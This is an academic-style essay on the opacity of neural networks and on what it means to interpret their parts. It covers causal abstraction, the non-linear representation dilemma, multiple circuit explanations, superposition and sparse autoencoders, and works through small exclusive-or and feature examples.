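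Boge's work gives some support to the causal claim. To get an explanation from a network, scientists must conceptualise its inputs and outputs, establish what the trained model represents, and connect this to underlying mechanisms using background knowledge. Boge's main example is a benchmark in which Baldi and colleagues trained networks to detect simulated particles. The networks did well with only low-level measurements, such as the momentum of particle tracks. They improved only modestly when also given quantities that physicists calculate from these measurements, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Baldi and colleagues concluded that the networks had learned the information in those quantities from the low-level measurements.

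The physicists could recognise this discovery because they already had the concepts, which they might lack in an exploratory search. Boge expects the gap between discovery and explanation to be especially wide when a model trained without labels finds something unexpected that scientists can only understand with radically new concepts. Such a gap can close, but perhaps slowly. Faraday, for example, took two decades to develop the concept of magnetic lines of force.

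Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* argues that the main obstacle to understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to its phenomenon. It starts with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which two kinds of coins lie on a board and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The board ends up segregated. How a programmer implements the rule doesn't affect what people can learn from the model. But the model explains segregation in actual cities only if there is evidence that people there move for similar reasons.

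Sullivan then compares three neural networks that she considers equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from pictures of moles. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance can be a sign of cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. Another, Deep Patient, was trained on the records of about 700,000 patients to predict diseases such as schizophrenia. Its link to the diseases themselves is weaker. The network predicted uncomplicated diabetes poorly, and its makers suspected that the frequency of tests was of little use for this prediction because doctors screen for diabetes routinely. Sullivan infers that the network partly tracks doctors' earlier decisions to order a test. The third network predicts people's sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Its makers took its success as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but it partly responds to grooming and photographic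 conventions, which are unrelated to those hormones.

This comparison makes a strong case that evidence matters, but it cannot show that interpretable parts are unimportant, because the opacity is the same in all three cases. Testing that claim would require two models with equally good evidence behind them, one with interpretable parts and one without. The doubts about the photograph network also depended on knowing something about what it responds to.

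Sullivan thinks understanding is very limited when users know only a model's inputs and outputs, and she recommends saliency maps, which highlight the areas of a picture that most affected a prediction. Such a map can show that a network recognises wolves by the snow in the picture. In a later paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, she adds that scientists need more transparency about the model's inner workings when a mistaken conclusion would do more harm.

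In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) accepts that trained networks are "largely semantically unintelligible" even when every weight can be inspected, but argues that this is mainly a problem when people treat a network's output as a claim that needs justification, as when a doctor bases a diagnosis on it. If the output only suggests where to look, the justification can come from elsewhere.

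In one of Duede's cases, mathematicians suspected a connection between the geometry of knots and an algebraic quantity called the signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric quantities, and it was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for chance. An analysis of which inputs affected its accuracy most pointed to three of them. From these the mathematicians defined a new quantity, the knot's slope, and made a conjecture. Computer searches turned up counterexamples, so they revised the conjecture and proved that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

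|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³

Here σ is the signature, vol is the volume, inj is the injectivity radius, and c is a constant. The network does not appear in the proof, so a reader can check the proof without interpreting any neurons.

In Duede's other case, researchers used a neural network to forecast where aftershocks would occur. They scored forecasts on how well places that had an aftershock were ranked above places that did not, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. The network scored 0.85, while the best existing theory scored 0.583. The researchers then compared the network's forecasts with the spatial patterns of known physical quantities. Three quantities, including the maximum change in shear stress, accounted for nearly all the variation in the forecasts, although none was an input or output of the network.

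The aftershock case counts against Facchini and Termine's claim that semantic opacity causes link opacity whenever it occurs. Seismologists learned from the model's forecasts which quantities to build into their theory, even though no one had interpreted its hidden neurons. Semantic opacity at one level leads to link opacity only if scientists cannot learn what they need at another level.

Boge and Duede also disagree less than it first appears. The mathematicians and the seismologists could both compare the network's behaviour with well-understood quantities, whereas Boge worries about research in which the right quantity is not yet among them. Scientists can often do without interpretable neurons as long as they can interpret something else, such as the inputs and outputs, but in a new field those may not be enough.

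### One problem or many?

People use "opacity" for many different things. *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* (2022) points out that some apply the word to an AI model's computational elements and others to the model itself, and that opacity can refer to a property of the system or to the situation of the people who deal with it.

*In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (Beisbart, 2026) starts from the complaints of scientists and commentators, such as the difficulty of accurately predicting a model's outputs. Beisbart asks whether these complaints are explained by Humphreys's epistemic opacity, which is ignorance of some relevant element of a process. Beisbart concludes that epistemic opacity applies to some forms of machine learning and is only a partial cause of the complaints. Another partial cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions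 of learned models.

The lack of a higher-level description is similar to semantic opacity but broader. For the digit network, "Neuron 12 responds to green" would be a higher-level description that gives one of the parts a meaning. "The network ignores the edges of the picture" would also be one, and it would help an engineer predict the outputs, but it would not interpret any neuron.

Beisbart suggests that researchers could clarify the term "opacity" by using it for all the difficulties, or by reserving it for the one specific problem that does most to explain them. The broader use seems better, because solving one of the problems often leaves the others in place. If the maker of the pump model published its weights, the operator could see millions of numbers but would still not know what they mean. If someone told the receptionist what a, b and c measure, the receptionist could answer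 the patient's question but would not learn what causes the illness. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, similarly argues that there are several kinds of interpretability, which differ in which parts of machine learning people want to explain and which parts they use to explain them.

Semantic opacity is a poor candidate for the single underlying problem. It explains well why researchers can't say what a network has learned, but not why they have trouble predicting its outputs. With only the card, the receptionist can predict every output of the rule without knowing what its variables mean.

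## What counts as interpreting a part of a model

The receptionist's card needs labels for its three letters, but anyone can write down labels, and wrong ones would look just as helpful as right ones. Deciding whether a user has interpreted a part of a model therefore requires a way to tell good assignments of meaning from bad ones.

### Interpretation in logic

Logicians can assign meanings to sentences exactly by giving them a *Tarskian interpretation*, named after Alfred Tarski. They choose a domain (the things the sentences are about), match each name with a thing in it, and match each predicate with the set of things it applies to. Fixed rules then determine which sentences are true.

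Suppose the domain is a factory's three pumps. "Hot" stands for the set of pumps 1 and 2, "leaking" for the set of pumps 2 and 3, and "stopped" for the set containing only pump 2. "Pump 1 is hot" is true because pump 1 is in the set for "hot". "Every hot and leaking pump is stopped" is true because pump 2 is the only pump in the sets for both "hot" and "leaking", and it is also in the set for "stopped". The meaning of each sentence follows from the meanings of its words and their arrangement, so nobody has to assign it separately.

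Facchini and Termine say that rule-based systems have this standard method and networks lack it, but the method does not single out the right interpretation even for rules. The sentence about pumps is also true of three employees if "hot" stands for the two who work nights, "leaking" for the two who work weekends, and "stopped" for the one who does both. A rule-based system would draw the same conclusions either way. Rule-based systems seem easy to interpret largely because a programmer had one interpretation in mind and chose words to fit it, whereas nobody chooses words for a network's hidden neurons.

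### Equations and networks

Equations in science also get their meaning from people who assign one. Boge, who distinguished how-opacity from what-opacity, uses the example of a damped oscillator, something that swings back and forth less and less:

d²X/dt² + γ · dX/dt + ω² · X = 0

In the equation for a mass on a spring, X is the mass's position, t is time, γ reflects friction, and ω reflects how fast the mass bounces. The same equation can describe the concentration of a chemical or the size of an animal population, and each symbol then takes on a new meaning. When people reinterpret a neural network's inputs, the meaning of its output changes too, but Boge argues that its weights and biases generally have no meaning under either interpretation.

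Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, places scientific models on a scale from fine-grained to highly idealised. With a fine-grained model, such as a linear regression, scientists can say systematically what most of the parts mean and how their arrangement contributes to that meaning. A highly idealised model might treat a flowing liquid as activity on a flat grid where time advances in steps. It captures the large-scale flow, but a physicist who took the grid for a feature of the liquid would draw false conclusions. Duede places deep networks at the idealised end because scientists have no good general reason to believe that individual units and weights stand for individual aspects of the world.

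This is a judgement about the evidence, and it allows exceptions. Boge also accepts that researchers can connect some neurons in image networks with edges or hues. In very small networks, researchers can give every part a meaning.

### Two networks for one function

The function "exclusive or" takes two statements and returns "true" if exactly one of them is true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Network A computes the function with two hidden neurons:

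h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = h₁ − 2h₂

Network B also has two hidden neurons, but they do something else:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = h₁ + h₂

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | A: h₁ | A: h₂ | A: output | B: h₁ | B: h₂ | B: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

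Both networks give the same output in every row. In network A, h₁ is the number of true statements, and h₂ is 1 only when both are true. The weight of −2 cancels the count of two when both statements are true. In network B, h₁ means "only the first is true", h₂ means "only the second is true", and the output is 1 if either holds.

A person who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which network was running. The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) makes the same point about minds in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, noting that a mapping from inputs to outputs does not determine what happens in between. The two interpretations are also not interchangeable, because network A's hidden neurons have the same values for (0, 1) as for (1, 0). Nothing in its hidden layer could therefore mean "only the first is true".

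### What makes an interpretation good

An interpretation needs a fixed rule that links activations to meanings. In network A, h₁ = 1 when the input is (1, 0) and when it is (0, 1), and "one statement is true" describes both cases. Reading h₁ = 1 as "the first is true" for (1, 0) and "the second is true" for (0, 1) would also be correct, but it isn't a fixed rule, because the same activation has two meanings and we can only tell which applies by looking at the input.

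The meanings of the parts should also explain what the whole does, just as the meanings of words explain the meaning of a sentence. Knowing that h₁ counts true statements does not explain why network A returns 0 for (1, 1), where the count is 2. A user also needs to know what h₂ means and how the output combines h₁ and h₂.

An interpretation should also correctly predict what happens when someone changes a part. If we give network A the input (1, 1) but force h₂ to 0, the output becomes 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. The interpretation predicts this output, even though 2 is not a truth value. Setting h₂ to the value for "not both" means that nothing is subtracted from the count of 2. In network B, forcing h₁ to 1 on the same input gives an output of 1, as expected if the network computes its output as though only the first input were true.

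Interventions like these matter because a part can carry information that the model never uses. Suppose an engineer adds a third hidden neuron to network A, h₃ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and connects it to the output with a weight of 0. Its activation shows perfectly whether only the first statement is true, but setting it to 1 or 100 doesn't change the output. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that research on language models often fails to distinguish the claim that people can read information from a model's activations from the claim that the model uses that information.

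Finally, an interpretation should allow a part to be wrong. When h₂ is 0 on the input (1, 1), it has the value for "not both" although both statements are true, and this mistake explains the wrong output. An interpretation that allows no mistakes is suspiciously easy to produce, because any neuron can be given a meaning that fits all its responses. If a neuron responds to sevens and to one smudged 1, one researcher could say that it means "seven" and was wrong about the 1, while another could say that it means "seven or that smudged 1" and has never been wrong.

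### Philosophical accounts of representation

Philosophers of mind propose similar requirements for a brain state to represent something in the world. Shea argues that an internal state represents something when it has a relation to the world that the system can exploit and takes part in internal processing, both in the service of a task. The relation may be a correlation, like the one between h₂ and "both are true", or a structural correspondence, like the one between a map and a town.

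Shea also argues that mentioning representation adds to an explanation when correct representation explains why a system succeeds at its task and misrepresentation explains why it fails. In a rifle, pulling the trigger moves a firing pin, which sets off the cartridge. Saying that the pin represents the pulling of the trigger adds nothing to this mechanical explanation.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, applies such ideas to language models. On her account, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. For example, a pattern might indicate whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and the model might use it to choose between "is" and "are". If the pattern had the value for "singular" after "the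 keys to the cabinet", it would misrepresent the subject, and the model would probably continue with "is".

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls the requirement about misrepresentation redundant for its own purposes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects it, arguing that representation and misrepresentation alone do not explain anything. The 2025 paper also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task, which makes claims about what a model represents less general. This is hardly a drawback for semantic opacity, since a user always has some purpose. The misrepresentation requirement is also worth keeping, because without it one could protect any interpretation of a neuron by adding exceptions.

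Even an interpretation that meets all these demands may leave it unclear exactly what the part represents. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that a serious theory must explain how a state can have determinate content rather than merely correlate with many things. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) adds that the usual talk of "features" obscures differences between kinds of content. A feature that is active in texts about Paris might represent the city, or the fact that Paris is the capital of France.

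Shea and Boge disagree about whether the parts of a network have content before anyone interprets them. For Shea, content arises from natural properties of the system and does not depend on an interpreter. Boge sees models as tools of conscious agents, and so holds that a network contains no inner model until a scientist constructs one. Shea could therefore say that the neurons of an unstudied network have meanings nobody knows, but Boge could not. On either view, the user of such a network cannot say what its neurons stand for.

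### Causal abstraction

Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, the field that studies the mechanisms inside networks, have turned the requirement about interventions into a formal test. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) starts from two causal models, each a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The low-level model L is the network, and the high-level model H is the algorithm that supposedly explains it.

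Two translations connect the models. One, written τ, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm. The other, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm fits the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The left side is obtained by intervening on the network, running it, and translating what results. The right side is obtained by translating the intervention, applying it to the algorithm, and running the algorithm. The two must be equal.

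For network A, the algorithm could have the variables "count" and "both" and the rule "output = count − 2 × both". If we give the network the input (1, 1) and force h₂ to 0, then h₁ = 2 and y = 2. In the algorithm's terms, the count is 2, "both" is 0 and the output is 2. Running the algorithm on the same input and setting "both" to 0 also gives a count of 2 and an output of 2. The network normally has h₂ = 0 on other inputs, such as (0, 1). Copying a value from another input like this is called an *interchange intervention*, and it is the kind of intervention researchers mostly use.

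Several neurons may represent something together. In an example by Geiger and colleagues, a network compares two numbers with a pair of neurons that work just like those in network B. The two neurons in the pair have equal values exactly when the numbers are the same, so the pair represents sameness, although neither neuron does alone.

Trained networks are usually messier than this. In earlier work that Geiger and colleagues describe, researchers trained a network to look at two pairs of objects and decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. Psychologists had proposed a simple method of judging each pair separately and then comparing the judgements. The researchers could not match these judgements with separate groups of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the space of activations, which replaces the neurons' values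 with weighted mixtures of them.

Rotating the activations can reveal meanings that no single neuron has. Suppose one neuron's activation is u + v and another's is u − v, where u is 1 if the items in the first pair match and 0 otherwise, and v is defined the same way for the second pair. Neither neuron has a simple meaning, but half their sum is u and half their difference is v. An interpreter who accepts such combinations still has to decide how complicated they can be.

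### Can any algorithm fit any network?

Geiger and colleagues describe a circuit that solves the task with the two pairs. One part computes whether the first pair is the same, and another computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No part computes whether the second pair is the same, but an outsider can always work this out from the other two values. For example, if the first pair is the same and the final answer is "yes", the second pair must be the same. With a suitable translation, the psychologists' method fits this circuit perfectly, although many people would deny that the circuit uses it.

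*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves the much more general result that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, if the translation can be as complicated as one likes. The proof assumes that the possible inputs form a list, finite or infinite. It also assumes that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and can lead to every possible output, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

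Networks A and B are too small for the theorem to apply. A's hidden layer produces the same values for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and B's produces the same values for (0, 0) and (1, 1). But Sutter and colleagues show that before training, transformers, the networks behind most language models, almost certainly produce different hidden-layer values for different inputs, if one ignores rounding.

Roughly, the theorem holds because the translation from the network's states to the algorithm's variables can itself compute those variables. For example, a network's first hidden layer might only copy the two inputs, while later layers compute exclusive or. A researcher who wants to find "both are true" in the first layer can write a table that lists the state (1, 1) as "yes" and the other states as "no". To "switch off" this variable, the researcher picks a state from the "no" list that leads to the output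 the algorithm requires. A colleague can find "only the first is true" in the same layer with a different table. Neither has discovered a step in the network's reasoning, because the layer only copies the inputs.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised this kind of problem in the 1980s and 1990s. They argued that a loose enough notion of computation would let ordinary physical objects count as running almost any program. A similarly loose notion of interpretation would give nearly every large network far too many interpretations.

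Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this problem occurs in practice. In one task, a language model is given a text saying that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and must continue with "Juana". The algorithm under test has a single inner variable for the order in which the names occur. The researchers trained translations to match this variable with the activations of language models from the Pythia family, and counted how often an interchange intervention had the effect that the algorithm predicts. With a flexible non-linear translation, the predicted effect occurred every time, even in untrained models with random weights. These models could not do the task, so the translation must have been finding the right name.

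In the task with two pairs, flexible translations failed to find one proposed algorithm, which just stored the first object and then computed the answer. Its score stayed near 50%, about what guessing would give, and Sutter and colleagues suspect that their translation was still not flexible enough. For the other algorithms, non-linear translations came close to a perfect score. Geiger and colleagues cite the difficulty of finding suitable interventions as a general feature of these experiments, but that description fits this algorithm much better than the others.

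### Limits on the translation

An obvious reply is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. In the experiment with the names, these scored almost perfectly only on the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that linear translations mostly reflect what the model has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument, and linear translations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task.

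Banning non-linear translations could also cause researchers to miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and the symbol's position in the pattern's size, which a linear translation cannot separate. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large language model trained on ordinary text, but Sutter and colleagues think the evidence for non-linear coding is already strong. Linearity is thus a reasonable default, but nobody has shown that every meaning in a network is encoded linearly.

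A better safeguard is to test an interpretation on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues trained the translation on one set of names and tested it on another, the score was low. A translation that has found the variable for the order of names should work for any names, whereas a table of memorised cases fails on new ones. Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, a network may implement every algorithm that some translation fits. They add that few of these algorithms explain much, because people usually want an explanation to also predict what the network will do in untested situations.

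There is evidence that a good interpretation can help predict how a model will behave in new cases. In one line of research, a model judges whether a price lies between two numbers. Once researchers had located the variables behind these judgements, they could better predict how the model would handle variants of the task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

Two papers from 2026 scrutinize the translation itself. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* scores a proposed algorithm and its translations for states and interventions as a unit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* identifies which changes to a network's representation are guaranteed to preserve an existing high-level explanation.

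A simple check is to run the same method on a random, untrained network. If it finds "order of the names" there just as easily, its success on a trained network is no reason to believe that the trained network has such a variable. Anyone who relies on an interpretation should therefore know how complicated the translation is and how well it works on an untrained network.

### Several explanations for one network

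Strict limits on the translation would still not guarantee a single interpretation, since Network A already has two. In the first, its neurons stand for "count" and "both". In the second, they stand for "at least one is true" and "both are true", and any output above 0 means "true". The output is then true if at least one statement is true but not both. This interpretation also correctly predicts the result of every swap of hidden values, but only whether the output will be positive, not its exact value, such as 2. The two interpretations are compatible, because "at least one" follows from the count, and they describe the same network at two levels of abstraction.

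Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for conflicting explanations. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute the exclusive-or function, then searched for explanations in the two ways researchers commonly use. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe these as identifying what role a given component plays and identifying which components perform a given role.

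Méloux and colleagues started from the components by listing the network's *circuits*, subsets of its neurons and connections that run from input to output. They found 85 circuits that computed exclusive or perfectly on their own. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 ways to read every neuron as a logical operation such as "and" or "or", which gave 45,543 explanations in total. When they started from the roles instead, they tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where the steps of one or the other fitted perfectly under interventions.

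When the hidden layers were widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations that started from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, probably because the network had fewer neurons to spare for each operation, but many explanations remained. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

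The totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible when they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A network can compute the same thing twice, in which case each explanation correctly describes one of the copies. Duplication can also mislead a researcher who switches off one of two neurons when either can do the job alone. Nothing changes, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the neuron has no role. The disagreement is more serious when one circuit supports different algorithms, because they give the same neurons different meanings.

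Later studies have found similar variety in language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under mild assumptions, several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. This is partly because different sets of connections can add up to the same result. Suppose four connections add 3, 1, 2 and 2 to a score, and the model answers "yes" if the score is above 3. The first two connections give 4, and so do the last two, so either pair alone produces a "yes". A large model has so many connections that such coincidences are bound to occur.

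It is less clear whether the different circuits amount to different explanations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input texts while keeping the task the same, in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The search method returned different circuits for different texts, but the circuits did the same job and were interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible choices that a researcher has to make during the analysis, and got circuits that were not interchangeable. The results are compatible because the studies varied different things, but the second result is more troubling for anyone who has to rely on a single analysis.

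*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested groups of neurons that seem to produce a language model's answer to a question, checking every subset of each group. Alternative sets of neurons that could produce the answer were common when the model's confidence in it was low and rarer when its confidence was high. Similarly, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), there is no unique way to break a model's activity down into features.

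One response is to ask when two interpretations are equivalent, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) does, instead of requiring a single one. Another is to accept that there can be several. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation that lets people predict and control a network may be good enough even if others would work equally well.

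This is convincing for an engineer who only wants to change how a model behaves and can test whether the change works. It is less convincing for an inspector who must certify that a digit network does not use colour. Two circuits may both reproduce all the network's answers in the tests, though only the second contains a neuron that responds to colour, so the inspector cannot certify the network from the first circuit alone.

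## When a part has no settled meaning

The exclusive-or networks had several good interpretations. Neuron 12 of the ordinary digit network, which responds to a mixture of curves, greens and sevens, seems to have none, so more background knowledge would not help a user interpret it. But an engineer who fails to interpret neuron 12 does not know whether it has no meaning or has one that nobody has found yet.

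### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

The engineer may be looking at the wrong part. In a *distributed representation*, several neurons together represent one thing, and each neuron helps to represent several things. For example, the two neurons with activations u + v and u − v had simple meanings only in combination.

Neurons in real models can respond to several seemingly unrelated things, and researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

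The best-known explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activation and letting the patterns overlap. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from the polysemanticity it is meant to explain. For example, the two neurons with activations u + v and u − v are both mixed, but they represent only two features between them, so the mixing is not due to a shortage of neurons.

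### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons, whose activations may be negative, and has to record three things that a text may contain:

| The text contains | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | 1 | 0 |
| A web address | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A legal citation | −0.5 | −0.87 |

On a diagram, these are three arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart. Neuron 1 has the same value for a web address and a legal citation, so anyone who looks at it alone will find it polysemantic.

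Later layers can still distinguish the features. They score each feature by multiplying each activation by the corresponding number in that feature's row and adding the results. For a Korean text, the activations are 1 and 0, so the score for Korean is 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. The scores for a web address and a legal citation are both −0.5. If the network turns negative scores into zero, only the score for Korean remains.

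The scheme works less well when features occur together. For a Korean text with a web address, the activations are the sum of two rows, 0.5 and 0.87. The scores are then 0.5 for Korean, 0.5 for a web address and −1 for a legal citation, so the right two features remain, but at half strength. If all three occur together, the arrows cancel out and both activations are 0, the same as for a text with none of the features. Superposition therefore suits features that are rarely active at the same time. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and a space with that many dimensions has room for a very large number of arrows almost at right angles to each other. Any two of them therefore interfere much less than in this example.

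### How a sparse autoencoder extracts features

A researcher who studies a real layer does not know the arrows in advance. Training a sparse autoencoder is a way to look for them. The researcher runs the model on a large amount of text, records the layer's activations for each word, and trains a second network to rewrite each record x in two steps:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

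The encoder turns x into f, a long list of feature activations, where g is usually the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's activation by that feature's arrow, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get x̂, its reconstruction of x. The b terms are constants. Training changes the weights and constants to reduce

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The left term is the reconstruction error. The right term penalizes the total activity of the features, with weight λ. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. Either way, the autoencoder has to represent each record with a few features from a large set, its *dictionary*.

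In the two-neuron example, an encoder can use the three arrows as its weights, with all constants at 0. It then turns a Korean text into (1, 0, 0), and the decoder returns exactly the original activations. For a Korean text with a web address, the encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the decoder returns about 0.25 and 0.43, half the original activations.

A fourth feature with the arrow (0.5, 0.87) solves this. If the encoder subtracts 0.5 from every score before it removes negatives, and the decoder doubles what remains, then exactly one feature is active for each single-feature text and for the combination, and the error is zero. Four features therefore score better than three on the training measure. A researcher would then report a feature for "Korean text with a web address", although the layer only records Korean and web addresses separately.

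### How features get their labels

The autoencoder identifies each feature only by number. Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and later dictionaries are much larger, so people usually have a language model write the labels. The model receives the passages on which a feature was most active and writes a short description, such as "legal citations". A judge, often another language model, then receives the description and new passages and predicts which of them activate the feature. If ten of twenty passages activate it and the judge sorts eighteen of the twenty correctly, the label scores 90%, while random guessing would average 50%. In a harder version, the judge estimates how active the feature is at every word.

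The score depends heavily on which passages are chosen as examples that do not activate the feature. If they are chosen at random, the label "legal citations" will score well even if the feature responds only to citations of tax cases, because random text rarely contains citations. A fairer test would include citations from other areas of law. Even a perfect score does not show that the model uses the feature. The extra neuron in network A, for example, had an outgoing weight of 0, so it could not affect the output.

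### Features that depend on the tool

In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. For one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 features each, only 30% of the features were common to different runs. If features were fixed constituents of the model, the runs should have found roughly the same ones. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect in three language models, with two collections of text and several autoencoder designs. Designs that keep a fixed number of features active varied more between runs than designs that penalize feature activity. They concluded that the features an autoencoder finds are a useful way to divide up a model's activations rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

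The model was the same in every run, so the variation came from the autoencoder. Someone who thinks the features are fixed could argue that the model has a million of them and that each run finds a different subset.

Also in 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues found evidence that this reply is at best half right. They compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features for the small language model GPT-2. When they moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one, some reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. Others closely resembled features already in the smaller dictionary and could replace them.

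They then trained another autoencoder on the arrows of a dictionary's features and found that many features have components of their own. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". With about four components per feature, the second autoencoder accounted for roughly 55% of the variation among 49,152 features. A bigger dictionary adds features that a smaller one lacked, but it also turns combinations of the smaller one's features into single new features, as happened with the fourth arrow. Neither "Einstein" nor "scientist" is a mistake, and no dictionary size is the correct one.

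Thomas Heap and colleagues tested the labels in the same year. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers, trained autoencoders on the resulting networks and had a language model label the features. These networks had learned nothing, yet the labels scored about as well as labels for the trained models. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activation and passes a scrambled version of it from layer to layer. An autoencoder can recover a feature for the word "dog" from these patterns, and "the word dog" is an accurate label for that feature.

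Heap and colleagues accept that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation, but they object to average scores, which do not show how many such features there are. They recommend comparing every result with one from an untrained network. The same check showed that the translations of Sutter and colleagues were too flexible.

### The return to neurons

Studying neurons directly avoids the errors and choices that an autoencoder adds. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason to return to neurons, and they test the common belief that neurons are too tangled to study this way. They looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. For example, the model should continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does", not "do".

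One test of a group of neurons replaces every activation outside the group with its average. Suppose the intact model scores the right verb 4 points above the wrong one, a model with everything averaged scores them equally, and the group alone produces a gap of 3.8. The group's *faithfulness* is then 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. A second test averages the group itself and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the gap falls to 0.2, the group's *completeness* is 0.2 / 4 = 0.05. A perfect group would have a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

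A group of about 200 neurons, out of more than 450,000 in the model, came close to perfect scores. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because those comparisons used a layer's output, which mixes the activations of its neurons. Using the activations from before the mixing made the groups about a hundred times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders.

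The result shows that neurons are economical units, but a unit can be economical without meaning anything in particular. In another experiment, which bears more directly on meaning, the model had to name the capital of the state where a given city lies. Small sets of neurons carried out single steps of this task, such as going from the city to its state, and Arora and colleagues could change the model's answer by changing those neurons.

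*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, argues that most neurons in modern networks have one main job. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was among those who first described polysemantic neurons. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

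Cammarata also rejects superposition as the explanation for the image model. The textbook evidence was a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find this circuit in 2019, reports that no later neuron reads the combination. Ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and data, made 99–100% of its last-layer neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions have one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for specific cars. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed cars together with unrelated things, but they did not.

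According to Cammarata, a seemingly arbitrary mixture of meanings in a neuron is often the result of growth during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who sees only the finished neuron could easily call it polysemantic.

The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher ignores it. For instance, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether that counts as one job or two is partly the researcher's decision. Cammarata admits this, calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns against treating the number as precise.

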